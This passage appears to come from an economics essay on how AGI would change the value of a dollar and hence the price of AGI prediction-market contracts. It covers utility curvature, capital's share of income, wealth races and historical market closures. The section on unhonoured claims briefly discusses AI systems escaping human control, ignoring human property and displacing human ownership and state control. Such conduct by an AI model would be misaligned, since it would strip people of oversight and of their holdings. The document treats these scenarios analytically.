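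All of this depends on people never tiring of good 2, even slightly. Jess Riedel objected in the comments that the shape of the utility function produces nearly the whole effect, and that automation has little to do with it. That seems right, and it means that k depends more on what people want than on how fast machines improve. Trammell's 2026 essay uses a less extreme pair of goods, food and string quartets, and assumes a limit to how much people can benefit from either. The quantity of food grows by 5% a year and that of quartets by 1%. Quartets eventually take up almost all spending, and their marginal utility also falls, but slowly.

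A related argument treats better goods as if they were new ones. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who observes that televisions have become both cheaper and much better. He argues that if future goods cost the same but are far better, a dollar will do more for its owner, and people should save more for that future. This works only for some improvements. If a television that is twice as good is worth the same as two old ones, a dollar buys twice as much television, and the planet formula gives a k of 1 with curvature 1 and a half with curvature 2. Better goods raise the value of a dollar if they offer something that no quantity of the old ones could, or if curvature is below 1.

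### How much new goods have helped so far

Trammell suggests estimating how fast the range of goods has grown by comparing how people invest with how they save. People choosing between safe and risky investments behave as if marginal utility falls fast with consumption, but when they decide how much to save for a richer future, they behave as if it falls slowly. New goods could explain the difference. A person who became three times richer overnight could spend the money only on today's goods, while a person who becomes three times richer over 30 years can also buy whatever people invent in the meantime.

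As a made-up example, suppose that curvature at any given moment is 4 and consumption grows by 2% a year, but people save as if their marginal utility falls by only 2% a year, which would normally imply a curvature of 1. Both can be true if the range of goods grows by 1.5% a year and the amount of each good by 0.5%. If AGI then raised consumption tenfold, with growth split the same way between new goods and more of each good, k would be 0.1, compared with 0.0001 if there were no new goods.

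This doesn't prove that new goods are the cause. Trammell mentions that people may also get used to comfort or want to keep up with their neighbours, and he doesn't claim that new goods are the main explanation. Even in this calculation, marginal utility falls every year, which matches his judgement that new goods have historically slowed the fall without reversing it.

AGI might be different, because the technology that automates production could also invent goods faster than ever. But to keep k at 1 after a tenfold rise in consumption, it would have to create ten times as many kinds of things worth having, each of which couldn't be replaced by more of the others. Nothing in the historical record suggests this is likely.

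### What could stay scarce

Another common reply to Musk is that robots can't make everything. Trammell lists goods that may stay in fixed supply, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested roads and flight paths, some aspects of governance, and the human touch.

These goods give people something to want after AGI, but they do much less to preserve the value of a fixed number of dollars. Suppose a week at a beautiful beach costs $1,000 today. AGI then multiplies everyone's dollar income by ten, while the number of beaches and the share of income people spend on them stay the same. The week now costs $10,000, so an extra $1,000 buys a tenth of a week, and k is 0.1 however much people love the beach. Being richer than other people is still valuable because beaches are scarce, but $1,000 no longer makes anyone much richer than others.

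**Status** works in the same way. Trammell notes that if everyone becomes three times richer, each person still has a reason to want more. But a given number of dollars moves that person up the ranking by less.

Alex Imas discusses **human attention** most thoroughly. He directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind and spoke with Trammell on the Patel podcast. Imas describes a possible future in which people spend much of their money in a "relational sector" of goods and services that they value partly because a human was involved. For example, a doctor's job might shrink to delivering the diagnosis and offering support, and patients might pay a lot for that. Imas doesn't predict this future, because nobody has collected the data needed to forecast it.

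Imas's team tested the idea by asking people how much they would pay, with real money, for an art print. People who heard it was the only copy valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, but the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist, and that 500 copies spoiled it. So people seem willing to pay for a human connection, at least now and for art. The fall in price also suggests that they want a connection that can't be shared widely, which makes it more like a beach than like good 2.

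Trammell doubts that human services will dominate spending. A Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that, once people had enough yurts and yogurt, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects people to find new things to buy again, though he says it could go either way.

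The dollar price of human services also matters for an AGI contract. If singers' pay rises along with everyone's dollar income, $1,000 buys fewer songs. If dollar incomes stay flat while machine-made goods get cheaper, $1,000 buys as many songs as before, and k could stay near 1. Which happens depends partly on how central banks respond to falling prices.

**Computing power**, and the energy to run it, may be a better candidate for something people never have enough of. For decades the price of computation halved about every 18 months. Trammell jokes that we were running out of uses for it just as fast. Recently the pattern has broken. Patel points out that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent now than three years ago, because better models have made each chip more useful. If AGI keeps finding valuable things to do with computing power, a person could go on buying more of it to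 run AI workers on their own projects, though a dollar buys less of it when rents rise.

**Longer life** could make the biggest difference. Jones treats it as an exception to his results because the marginal utility of extra years doesn't fall sharply the way that of extra consumption does. His numbers allow a rough estimate of k. With curvature 2, a year of life at ten times today's consumption is worth 6.9 on his scale, and one more dollar of consumption is worth 1/40,000 to the average American today. If a winner could buy an extra healthy year for $276,000, each dollar would do as much good as a dollar does now, and k would be 1. At $2.8 million a year, k would be about 0.1, still ten times its value if the winner could buy only more of the usual things.

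This argument works only if people can always buy another year of life. If the treatments are cheap, or governments provide them to everyone, people will already have them and the $1,000 will add nothing. People may also care less about an extra year if they won't live it for another century.

Some people don't seem to run out of wants. On the podcast, Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his Meta shares into spending money but prefers to let Meta build more data centres. Musk wants to build launchers on the moon. That seems inconsistent with the claim that money won't matter, though perhaps he wants control. Trammell adds that people who never have enough tend to save more, so in the long run they may own most of the wealth.

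Many of these people want influence, which is also a contest, so $1,000 won't go far when their rivals have become richer too. But if someone wants to create as many happy beings as possible, and each new life is as good as the last, their curvature is zero and k equals the factor by which a dollar's purchasing power grows. If a dollar buys five times as many happy lives after AGI, k is 5.

### The effect on an AGI contract

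Return to a trader whom Musk has persuaded completely. They expect AGI to multiply their consumption by ten at steady prices before they can spend their winnings, and they have a curvature of 2 and no interest in new goods. Their k is 0.01. If they believe that AGI has a 40% chance, YES is worth less than a cent to them. If they are 90% sure, it is worth 8 cents. They should therefore buy NO at the 14-cent price of Polymarket's OpenAI contract, despite being nearly certain of AGI, because NO pays in the one future where they'll need the money. (A stronger version of this reasoning holds that nobody can profit from a bet on AGI at all.)

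Now let each assumption fail in turn, keeping the believed chance at 40%.

If output hasn't exploded by the time the winner can spend the money, the price moves most of the way back. A winner who is only 20% richer than they would have been without AGI has a k of about 0.7, so YES is worth 32 cents.

If marginal utility falls more slowly, the price rises but usually stays below 40 cents. It is 6 cents with curvature 1, and 14 cents with curvature 2 and a fivefold increase in the range of goods. The price would exceed 40 cents only if AGI created new things to want faster than it created the means to buy them, or if the trader had an unusual aim, such as creating happy lives.

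If the gains go to other people, the distortion can easily change direction. A trader whose income stays the same would pay the full 40 cents, and one whose income halves would pay 73 cents. Khosla questioned the assumption that everyone will grow richer, which is also the assumption with the least support. Decades of evidence on saving and investment suggest that people value an extra dollar less as they grow richer, but the only support Musk offers for everyone growing richer is a prediction of universal high income.

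## The case that owning capital will decide who prospers

A stronger version of Khosla's doubt about who gets the gains is that if AI can do people's jobs better and more cheaply than they can, employers have no business reason to pay wages, and the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Money would then matter more after AGI than before, because most people would have no way to earn it.

### Money that buys results

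*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) begins with the claim that money today can easily buy a factory but often can't buy talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, began two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far surpassed it. Talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about a rich person's offer.

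AI removes these obstacles. If one AI system is a brilliant researcher, its owner can copy it, so anyone with enough computing power can have a thousand of them. Money then buys results directly. People who have only their labour to sell lose their usual route to wealth and influence, because a richer rival can rent AI that is just as clever.

L Rudolf L grants that a basic income could keep everyone comfortable. In his best case, society would resemble a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change their social position. He doubts that politics would reduce this inequality. *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that he relies on, attributes large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. He also thinks that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed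 skilled workers, and that AI would remove that reason.

L Rudolf L later added a note to his essay to correct the many readers who took "capital" to mean only money, or who thought the essay was mainly about inequality between people. By capital he also means factories and data centres, and his main worry is that society will have less reason to care about humans at all, while those who already hold power become harder to remove. He also wasn't telling people to get rich, and writes that he will be sad if anyone reads the essay and takes a job in quantitative finance.

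The essay supports buying an AGI contract less strongly than its title suggests. A comfortable citizen of the richer Norway may have no influence and still have little use for another $1,000. The exception is someone with a big project, who could now spend the money on AI researchers.

### Why machines have needed workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, looks more closely at who would end up with the wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he will probably be right about the future, although they think he was wrong about the past.

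They argue that he was wrong about the past because capital and labour need each other. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As hammers pile up, each one earns less for its owner, while workers become more valuable because they have better tools. So when the rich save, wages rise and the return on wealth falls. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, has stayed between 20% and 40% in developed countries.

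The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms switch from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If wages rise by 10% relative to that cost and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Suppose that owners of capital receive 40% of income and capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the return on capital falls to a quarter of its old level relative to wages, and the owners' share of income drops to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, the return falls much less, and their share rises to 49%. After ten doublings it would be 96%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace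 labour, at least in the United States.

They expect this to change once robots and computers can do everything that production requires, including making more robots. No industry has reached that point. In his later conversation with Patel, Trammell pointed out that computers and electronics, which are made in some of the most automated factories, have a capital share of only about 50% across the whole supply chain. People still design the machines, mine the materials and maintain the plants. If machines did all of that work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit what additional capital could produce.

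### How wealth gaps would compound

Wealth is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, which would give the United States an income Gini of 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

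But people hold very different assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses don't help build robots or run data centres. The richest 1% hold 54% of the public shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income score could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

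In practice some people save more and invest better than others. Suppose two families start out equally rich after AGI. One reinvests its income and grows its wealth by 20% a year, and the other manages 15%. After 30 years the first family is 3.6 times as rich as the second, and after a century it is 70 times as rich. Today the second family's children could partly catch up by finding good jobs, but in this world no job pays enough to matter.

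Large investors also get into companies earlier. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and Trammell and Patel complained that ordinary retirement savers couldn't invest directly in xAI. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, which weakens that complaint, but ordinary savers still come in after years of growth that went to earlier investors. Trammell and Patel think only a steep worldwide tax on capital, or something close to it, could stop the gap from widening.

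### Must the workers' share fall to nothing?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share could climb to 60% or 70% and stop there. It would reach 100% only if human labour became worthless in every task or capital kept accumulating forever.

Investors add capital only while the return covers their impatience and the machines' loss of value. Fast progress increases that loss, because next year's AI chip makes this year's obsolete. Albrecht suggests that cutting-edge AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year. He adds 3% for impatience, which makes the required return 33%. For accumulation to continue, the return must stay above that level however much capital already exists. If a shortage of land or energy pushes the return below that, accumulation stops and workers keep some share of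 income.

A robot factory that could copy itself within a year would earn a return of about 100%, well above the 33% that looks enormous today, so obsolescence alone doesn't rule out the extreme outcome. Albrecht's requirement that the return stay high *forever* is harder to meet. It matters a lot for who owns wealth in the 22nd century, but much less for a contract that pays by 2030, when workers will probably still earn something even if AGI has arrived.

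The day after Albrecht's post, Trammell and Patel added a note explaining that by full automation they mean labour would no longer be *necessary* for making the things people value, but people might still work, and wages might even be very high. Trammell has since said that the effect on the overall capital share is ambiguous in theory. Workers' share could hold up if people came to spend most of their money on human services, though he doubts they will.

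Zvi Mowshowitz is more critical of Albrecht in *Dos Capital*. He asks why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so completely. The objection is fair for that world, but Albrecht is mainly interested in the years before it.

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds the assumptions absurd. They require people to keep owning the capital while AI systems make better investments than people can, and everyone to respect property claims as large as a galaxy. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with all of it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, likewise thinks the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

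Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be such a problem. He would happily accept having a thousand times what he has now and not ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could provide this for everyone. Patel considers such gaps hard to justify however well the poorest live. Mowshowitz concedes that people are often right to fear great wealth because it turns into power.

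An AGI contract's value to a person depends on their own consumption, regardless of who is right about fairness. With curvature 1, someone who consumes a thousand times as much as they would have without AGI has a k of 0.001, however much other people own.

### A worker and an owner in the same world

Capital can become the economy's main source of income without an extra dollar becoming more useful to an individual, though people often assume that one implies the other.

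Suppose the workers' share of income falls from 60% to 30% while total income triples. Capital is now the main source of income, but workers as a group earn 50% more than they would have without AGI. At steady prices, a typical worker's k is 0.67 with curvature 1 and 0.44 with curvature 2, so workers need an extra dollar less even though their share of income has halved.

In the world of mass job loss, the bookkeeper's income falls from $50,000 to $12,000. The landlord owns AI shares, and in this made-up example the landlord's consumption rises from $100,000 a year to $500,000. Both think there is a 40% chance of AGI, and prices stay the same.

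| | Consumption without AGI | Consumption with AGI | k, curvature 1 | YES price | k, curvature 2 | YES price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $50,000 | $12,000 | 4.2 | 74 cents | 17 | 92 cents |
| Landlord | $100,000 | $500,000 | 0.2 | 12 cents | 0.04 | 3 cents |

If YES costs 40 cents, the bookkeeper wants to buy it and the landlord wants to buy NO, even though they agree completely about AGI. The bookkeeper is buying insurance from the landlord, who pays out only if AGI arrives, when $1,000 would hardly matter to a landlord.

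To be fully insured for one year, the bookkeeper would need to buy 38,000 YES contracts for $15,200. That would leave $34,800 to spend that year whether or not AGI arrived. But the job wouldn't come back the year after, and covering 20 years would take 20 times as many contracts and cost $304,000, which few bookkeepers have. People with the highest k often have the least money to bet, so they may move the price very little.

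Wages can also fall without disappearing. On the podcast, Imas described how telephone companies automated switchboard operators' work between 1920 and 1940. The operators found other work, but at lower pay. Someone whose income drops by 20% has a k of 1.25 with curvature 1 and 1.56 with curvature 2. If they hold the same 40% belief, they would pay 45 or 51 cents for YES, respectively.

### Do high returns make a dollar more valuable?

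One argument holds that even the landlord should want the payout. If robots multiply quickly, investments might earn huge returns after AGI, so a dollar received when AGI arrives could grow into many dollars. That would seem to make it worth more than a dollar received in an ordinary year.

It does grow into more, but so does every other dollar the person has. Take someone who has $100,000 on the day the contract pays and plans to invest it all for ten years before spending it. Without AGI, the money doubles. With AGI, it grows tenfold, and prices stay the same. The high returns then work just like the falling prices in the planet argument. If R is the growth of a dollar with AGI divided by its growth without AGI (here 5), then

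k = R^(1−γ).

With curvature 1, the high returns make no difference. With curvature 2, k is 0.2, and a trader with a 40% belief would pay only 12 cents for YES. With curvature 0.5, k is 2.2, and the same trader would pay 60 cents. If the trader spends some of the money at once, k moves in the same direction but by less. Economists' estimates of curvature are rarely below 1, so high returns by themselves are more likely to lower the price of YES than to raise it.

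The calculation holds the person's wealth fixed on the day of the payout, and wealth has to include the value of future income. This matters for the bookkeeper, who has no savings and expects $12,000 a year in benefits whatever investments earn. Suppose the bookkeeper can live on the benefits and invest a small payout, which grows tenfold in ten years. Suppose also that the doubling expected in ordinary times would just make up for the wait. With curvature 1, k is then about 21 instead of 4.2. High returns make the bookkeeper poorer in relative terms, because fixed future payments are worth less when money can grow so fast elsewhere.

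### A race to be rich before AGI

Wealth might also determine who gets control of the AI workers in the first place. Maresca (2025) models this idea in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*.

All households begin equally rich, and each year they decide how much to consume and how much to save. Each year also brings some chance that transformative AI arrives. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI workers replace all human workers. The number of workers stays the same, so the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI workers depends on how much capital it holds at that moment:

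household's share ∝ (household's capital / average capital)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI workers. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of them. Higher values favour the richest more. Maresca doesn't specify whether markets or politics would produce this allocation.

A household with a dollar to save can buy capital or lend the dollar. Capital earns the usual return and also brings a bigger share of the AI workers if AI arrives next year. A loan earns only interest, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate exceeds the usual return on capital by enough to make up for the lost chance at more AI workers. This gap is larger if AI is likely to arrive soon, if λ is high, or if the future wages of AI workers are worth a lot.

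| | One-year interest rate, Cotra forecast | One-year interest rate, Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No competition (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| Shares proportional to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Strong advantage for the richest (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% |

The two columns use different beliefs about when AI will arrive. One comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has published detailed AI forecasts, and the other from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users gave earlier dates more weight. The large increase comes from having any competition, and making wealth count for more adds little.

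The households gain nothing from the race because they all save the same amount and end up with equal shares of AI workers, after years of consuming less than they wanted. They save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real people also differ greatly in wealth, and many don't expect transformative AI.

In this model, wealth is very valuable at the moment of invention, but that isn't necessarily a reason to buy YES, because a YES contract pays only after AGI has arrived. If the money comes after the allocation, the winner can't use it to get a larger share. They can only invest it at the returns available to everyone, and those returns don't raise k because Maresca assumes curvature 1.

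The NO holder is in a better position. If the date passes without AGI, households are still competing for wealth, and the NO payout can buy capital that counts towards the next possible allocation. They are also still scrimping, while households in the AGI future no longer have to compete and can consume much more. The model therefore implies a k below 1 for a payout that arrives after the allocation, so wealth competition lowers the price of YES.

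A contract that pays on an early announcement could have the opposite effect. If OpenAI announces that it has built AGI and the contract pays out two years before AI replaces most workers, the winner has time to buy capital. The announcement might also convince everyone that the allocation is near, which would make a dollar held then unusually valuable. How much capital that dollar buys depends on how far share prices have already jumped.

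The result also relies on a fixed number of AI workers. In reality, people can build data centres after AGI, so latecomers could still buy AI labour. Allowing for this would make the moment of invention matter less and weaken the reason to race, but Maresca leaves that extension for later work.

### AI shares as insurance

If AI threatens a household's income, buying shares in AI companies seems like an obvious defence. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) works out what this would do to share prices. Its abstract states that AI generated the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, tests and preface, and AI agents produced nearly all the rest.

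In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. The gains go to people who own private AI companies, which the household can't invest in. It can buy shares in public AI companies, whose dividends grow by a factor of 3.2, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

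Chen's household has a curvature of 4, so a 25% drop in consumption raises the marginal utility of a dollar to 3.2 times what it was. AI shares pay most when the household needs money most, so it bids up their price. If the annual chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. At a 0.1% chance, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, because nobody collects dividends after extinction. With a 1% annual chance of a singularity, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, but only 1.7 times as much if a fifth of singularities end in extinction.

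Chen acknowledges in the preface that the agents missed relevant literature and that one proposition, about households that would rather block AI, is wrong as written because Chen's instructions were flawed. That proposition doesn't affect the share prices. The formula for non-AI shares is short enough to check by hand, and it does give 13.3. The choices of curvature and a 25% loss matter far more than who wrote the text.

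The same household has a k of 3.2, so if it gives AGI a 40% chance, it would pay 68 cents for YES on an AGI contract. Chen also considers a larger singularity, in which total consumption grows tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share. Its consumption halves, k rises to 16, and it would pay 91 cents. If, with the same technology, the government taxes away 30% of the AI owners' consumption and wastes 27% of the proceeds, the household ends up with 3.5 times its original consumption. Its k then drops below 0.01, and YES is worth less than a cent to it.

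### Why buy a contract and not AI shares?

A worker who wants insurance can buy AI shares or YES contracts. Suppose the bookkeeper has $10,000 and expects AI shares to rise to 3.2 times their price if AGI arrives, in line with the dividends in Chen's model. The shares would then be worth $32,000. The bookkeeper could get the same amount by keeping about $6,400 in cash and spending the rest on YES contracts at 14 cents. If AGI didn't arrive by the contracts' deadline, only the $6,400 would be left.

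So the shares are the better deal unless they would lose more than about 36% of their value without AGI. That could happen, since their price today may already reflect high expectations for AI. But shares have no expiry date, so if AGI arrives a month after the contracts' deadline, the shares still rise while the contracts are worth nothing.

The contract has some advantages. It pays a known sum, while the bookkeeper might pick the wrong AI company, or competition might pass the gains on to customers. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually kept only a small part of the profits it created. Railways, for instance, benefited people who shipped goods more than the railways' owners. Trammell and Patel add that share prices could fall after AGI even while dividends rise, because higher interest rates make future dividends worth less today. That fall would matter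 to someone who has just lost a job and needs to sell.

The contract's payoff is also more concentrated than a share's. At 14 cents, each dollar spent on YES becomes about seven if AGI arrives in time. A person with very little to invest may prefer that to a share that only triples, especially if their job is at risk.

Neither matches the worker's loss very well, since the job might disappear long before or after either pays off. Axios' *You can now see the odds of AI replacing your job* (2026) reports that anxiety about AI is already leading people to bet on tech layoffs. A contract on bookkeeping layoffs would match the bookkeeper's risk more closely than one on what OpenAI says about its models.

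Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a still closer match in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. A fund would buy a broad mix of shares, bonds and property from around the world and split each unit into two claims. One claim becomes the full unit if robots take most jobs by a set date, and the other does if they don't. The trigger might be a fall in the labour force participation rate, the share of people who work or want to, from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. Workers would buy the first claim and investors the second. Workers who lost their wages would then receive assets when assets had become the main source of income, without having to buy them at that day's prices.

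## The case that financial claims will not be honoured

Like every plan to prosper by holding capital, Hanson's fund for workers depends on courts still enforcing ownership. Some people doubt that courts will do so, because they think whoever is in charge after AGI will have little reason to care who owned what before. They can still accept that an extra dollar would be very useful in that world.

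A winning AGI contract could become worthless in at least four ways. A government could seize private wealth, the people who control AGI could give goods to those they favour, AI systems that nobody controls could ignore human property, or the exchange that owes the money could fail.

### Four ways to lose a winning bet

Governments have always been able to seize property, but they have usually needed its owners. People who worry about seizure sometimes compare today's investors with the French nobility before the Revolution. The king had to care about the nobles, and the nobles about the peasants, partly because of what they produced. If AGI does all the work, a government doesn't need its citizens' labour, and if AI also runs the army, citizens can do little to resist. Kulveit expects humans' shares of capital and of the useful capacity for violence to fall to zero, followed by their control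 over the state.

Seizure might also look legal. People with the best AI could make the law so complicated that small shareholders lose their stakes through due process. For example, a company's largest owners might have a second company buy everyone else's shares at a surprisingly low price.

Another possibility is that ownership stops determining who gets what. If one company's AGI left every rival far behind and its leaders decided how to use the world's factories and land, they might run a command economy without prices, or keep money but redistribute it. The leaders' favour would then matter more than savings. In one version of this argument, AI servants throughout the economy talk to everyone and judge who deserves what. A founder's old friend might receive an island, while a billionaire who once sued the company might receive a basic ration. Another $1,000 from an AGI contract would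 not change what either of them received.

Resources would be allocated by favour only if one group had almost complete control. If several companies and governments have powerful AI, they will want to trade, which requires prices and some agreement about who owns what. Even a single group in full control might let people keep their savings, since honouring small balances would take almost none of its resources.

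Humans might also lose control of AI altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. Yudkowsky says that expecting a superintelligence to respect human property law is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might respect each other's property and take only what belongs to humans. He says groups that lost power but still had a lot of wealth have often been treated this way.

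The failure of an exchange is a much smaller event. The exchange might go bankrupt, or an AI-assisted cyberattack might corrupt its records. If AI can fake any document, a customer might also struggle to prove what the exchange owes them. Markets can also close, and *August 1914* (Taylor, 2014) describes how stock markets around the world did so when the First World War began. Shareholders still owned their shares but could no longer sell them in the usual way.

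### Owners who are diluted, not robbed

Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that human owners could lose their position even if nobody takes anything from them. The paper's example is the landowning aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Because factories and railways needed huge investments, aristocrats seemed perfectly placed to profit from them. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best, in many countries without any violence.

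Beren thinks this happened because most of the growth came from new kinds of capital. Many industrialists began with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and reinvested the profits, so an aristocrat who wanted a slice of everything had no way to buy it. Investors today have a similar problem, because an index fund doesn't hold the start-ups that may become the largest companies. Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, since they didn't know how much a factory there would earn. Beren expects AI agents to benefit from the same ignorance among human investors, keeping a little of the value they create and reinvesting it.

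Even if existing owners lose only 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. Beren thinks that incumbents today capture less than half of new value, which would make the decline much faster.

But a shrinking share can still be worth more. Suppose humans start by owning everything and lose a tenth of their share each time the economy doubles. After five doublings they own 59% of an economy 32 times as large, so they are 19 times as rich. Beren says almost everyone might live in great abundance while humanity's share falls towards zero. An AGI contract would then pay in full. If a trader's consumption rose 19-fold at steady prices, k would be about 0.05 with curvature 1. Dilution therefore affects the price the same way shared abundance does, even though it may be a disaster for human control of the future.

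Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the comparison with aristocrats in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the few families who kept their titles and fortunes, whereas nobles made up around 1% of the population in France before 1789 and perhaps 10% in Castile. A third argued that if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, it is as if the aristocrats had owned half the capital and half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. Such aristocrats would probably have kept their position. Beren's conclusion therefore depends a lot on whether AI systems pursue interests of their own.

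### Russia, China and the markets that stopped

Russia is the best-documented case of shareholders losing everything. About 425 companies traded in St Petersburg at some point between 1865 and 1917, according to Investment Office. The value of the Russian market rose from 11.9 billion rubles in 1900 to 21.1 billion in 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Russian Empire)*. The St Petersburg exchange closed when the First World War began, reopened briefly in 1917, and then stayed shut for 75 years.

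On February 8, 1918, the Soviet government repudiated all tsarist government bonds. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope*, tracked the Paris price of a bond issued in 1906. It still traded at 55% of its face value the day after the repudiation, never fell below 45% in the next two years, and reached 62.5% in October 1919.

Investors still hoped that someone would pay. The Bolsheviks might lose the civil war, newly independent countries such as Poland might take on part of the debt, or France might compensate its own investors, as it had for about half of their losses when Mexico repudiated its debts in the 1860s. Russian securities made up about 4.5% of French private wealth, and 1.6 million investors registered claims in 1919. French investors waited 78 years for a settlement. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million so that it could borrow from Western countries again,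 according to Gateway to Russia's *How millions of tsarist bonds owned by Europe became worthless overnight*.

China followed a similar course. The Shanghai stock market closed when Japanese forces arrived in December 1941, reopened in 1946, and closed again in 1949, the year Communist forces took the city. The present exchange opened in December 1990. Investment Officer, reporting on a long-running study of investment returns, lists total losses in Russia in 1917, China in 1949 and Russia again in 2022. The 2022 loss fell on foreign investors, who could no longer sell their Russian shares, while Russians kept trading the same companies in Moscow.

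French nobles lost less in the Revolution than people commonly think. The revolutionary government abolished feudal dues and confiscated the land of nobles who fled or were condemned, but many who stayed kept their estates. In 1825 the restored monarchy granted nobles who had lost land about a billion francs in compensation.

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets, including those that had shut down, to find out how much such events matter to investors in general. From 1921 to 1996, US shares gained 4.3% a year after inflation, more than those of any other country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8%. American history is therefore a biased guide to the safety of shares.

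NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarises an earlier version of their work, which compared two global indices. One excluded the markets that closed for good and gained 4.86% a year. The other included them, on the assumption that their investors lost half their money, and gained 4.74%. The closures therefore mattered little to someone who owned shares all over the world, but a lot to someone who owned only Russian ones. Markets that closed for good fell by 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for markets that closed and later recovered. Investors had noticed trouble, but they clearly didn't expect to lose everything.

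Bialkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think these estimates are too optimistic. The published study raised the assumed loss to 75%, but they argue for 100% in Russia and China. They also count Germany in 1933, Austria in 1938 and France in 1940 as total losses, because regimes that could strip anyone of their rights made the purchasing power of money meaningless. This overstates the average shareholder's loss, and they call their own figure an upper bound. But it describes well what happened to the people those regimes persecuted, even if their shares still had a quoted price.

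Where ownership did survive, large losses could reverse. Credit Suisse (2015) reports that German shares lost 88% of their real value in the Second World War and its aftermath, then rose by 4,373% between 1949 and 1959. Someone who held them throughout would have ended up with roughly five times their original wealth. Japanese shares lost 96% and then rose by 1,565%, which still left their owners about a third poorer than before the war. The winner of an AGI contract cannot recover losses this way, because dollars carry no claim on rebuilt factories.

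### How far the comparison goes

The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) has continuous records since 1900 for 21 countries. Adding Russia and China, excluding the decades when their markets were closed, gives nearly 2,800 years of national stock-market history with three total losses. That is about one total loss per country every thousand years. The true rate is probably higher, since countries with complete records tend to be the ones where nothing went badly wrong.

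Those countries also went through a lot of technological change. About 80% of the value of the US stock market in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, and railways shrank from 63% of the market to less than 1%. Many companies failed, but the legal system that protected their shareholders survived. The major seizures came from war, revolution and foreign occupation. If AGI is like earlier technologies, it will ruin some companies but leave property law intact.

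The historical rate at which financial claims were not honoured is useful for estimating ordinary political risk, but much less so for the risks specific to AGI. The main reason is that earlier technologies such as railways never made a government independent of its people. The Bolsheviks needed workers too. A country with AGI might not, and no past case shows how rulers behave when they can do without everyone else. There is also little historical evidence about AI systems that nobody controls, or about a single company that outgrows every state.

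Seizure also looks less likely in today's rich countries than in Russia in 1917, where relatively few people had shares to defend. Securities made up only 2% of Russia's national assets in 1912–1914, compared with 41% in Britain. A US government that cancelled shares today would be taking the retirement savings of a large part of the electorate, which is a strong deterrent for as long as the electorate has power.

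### Reasons to keep paying

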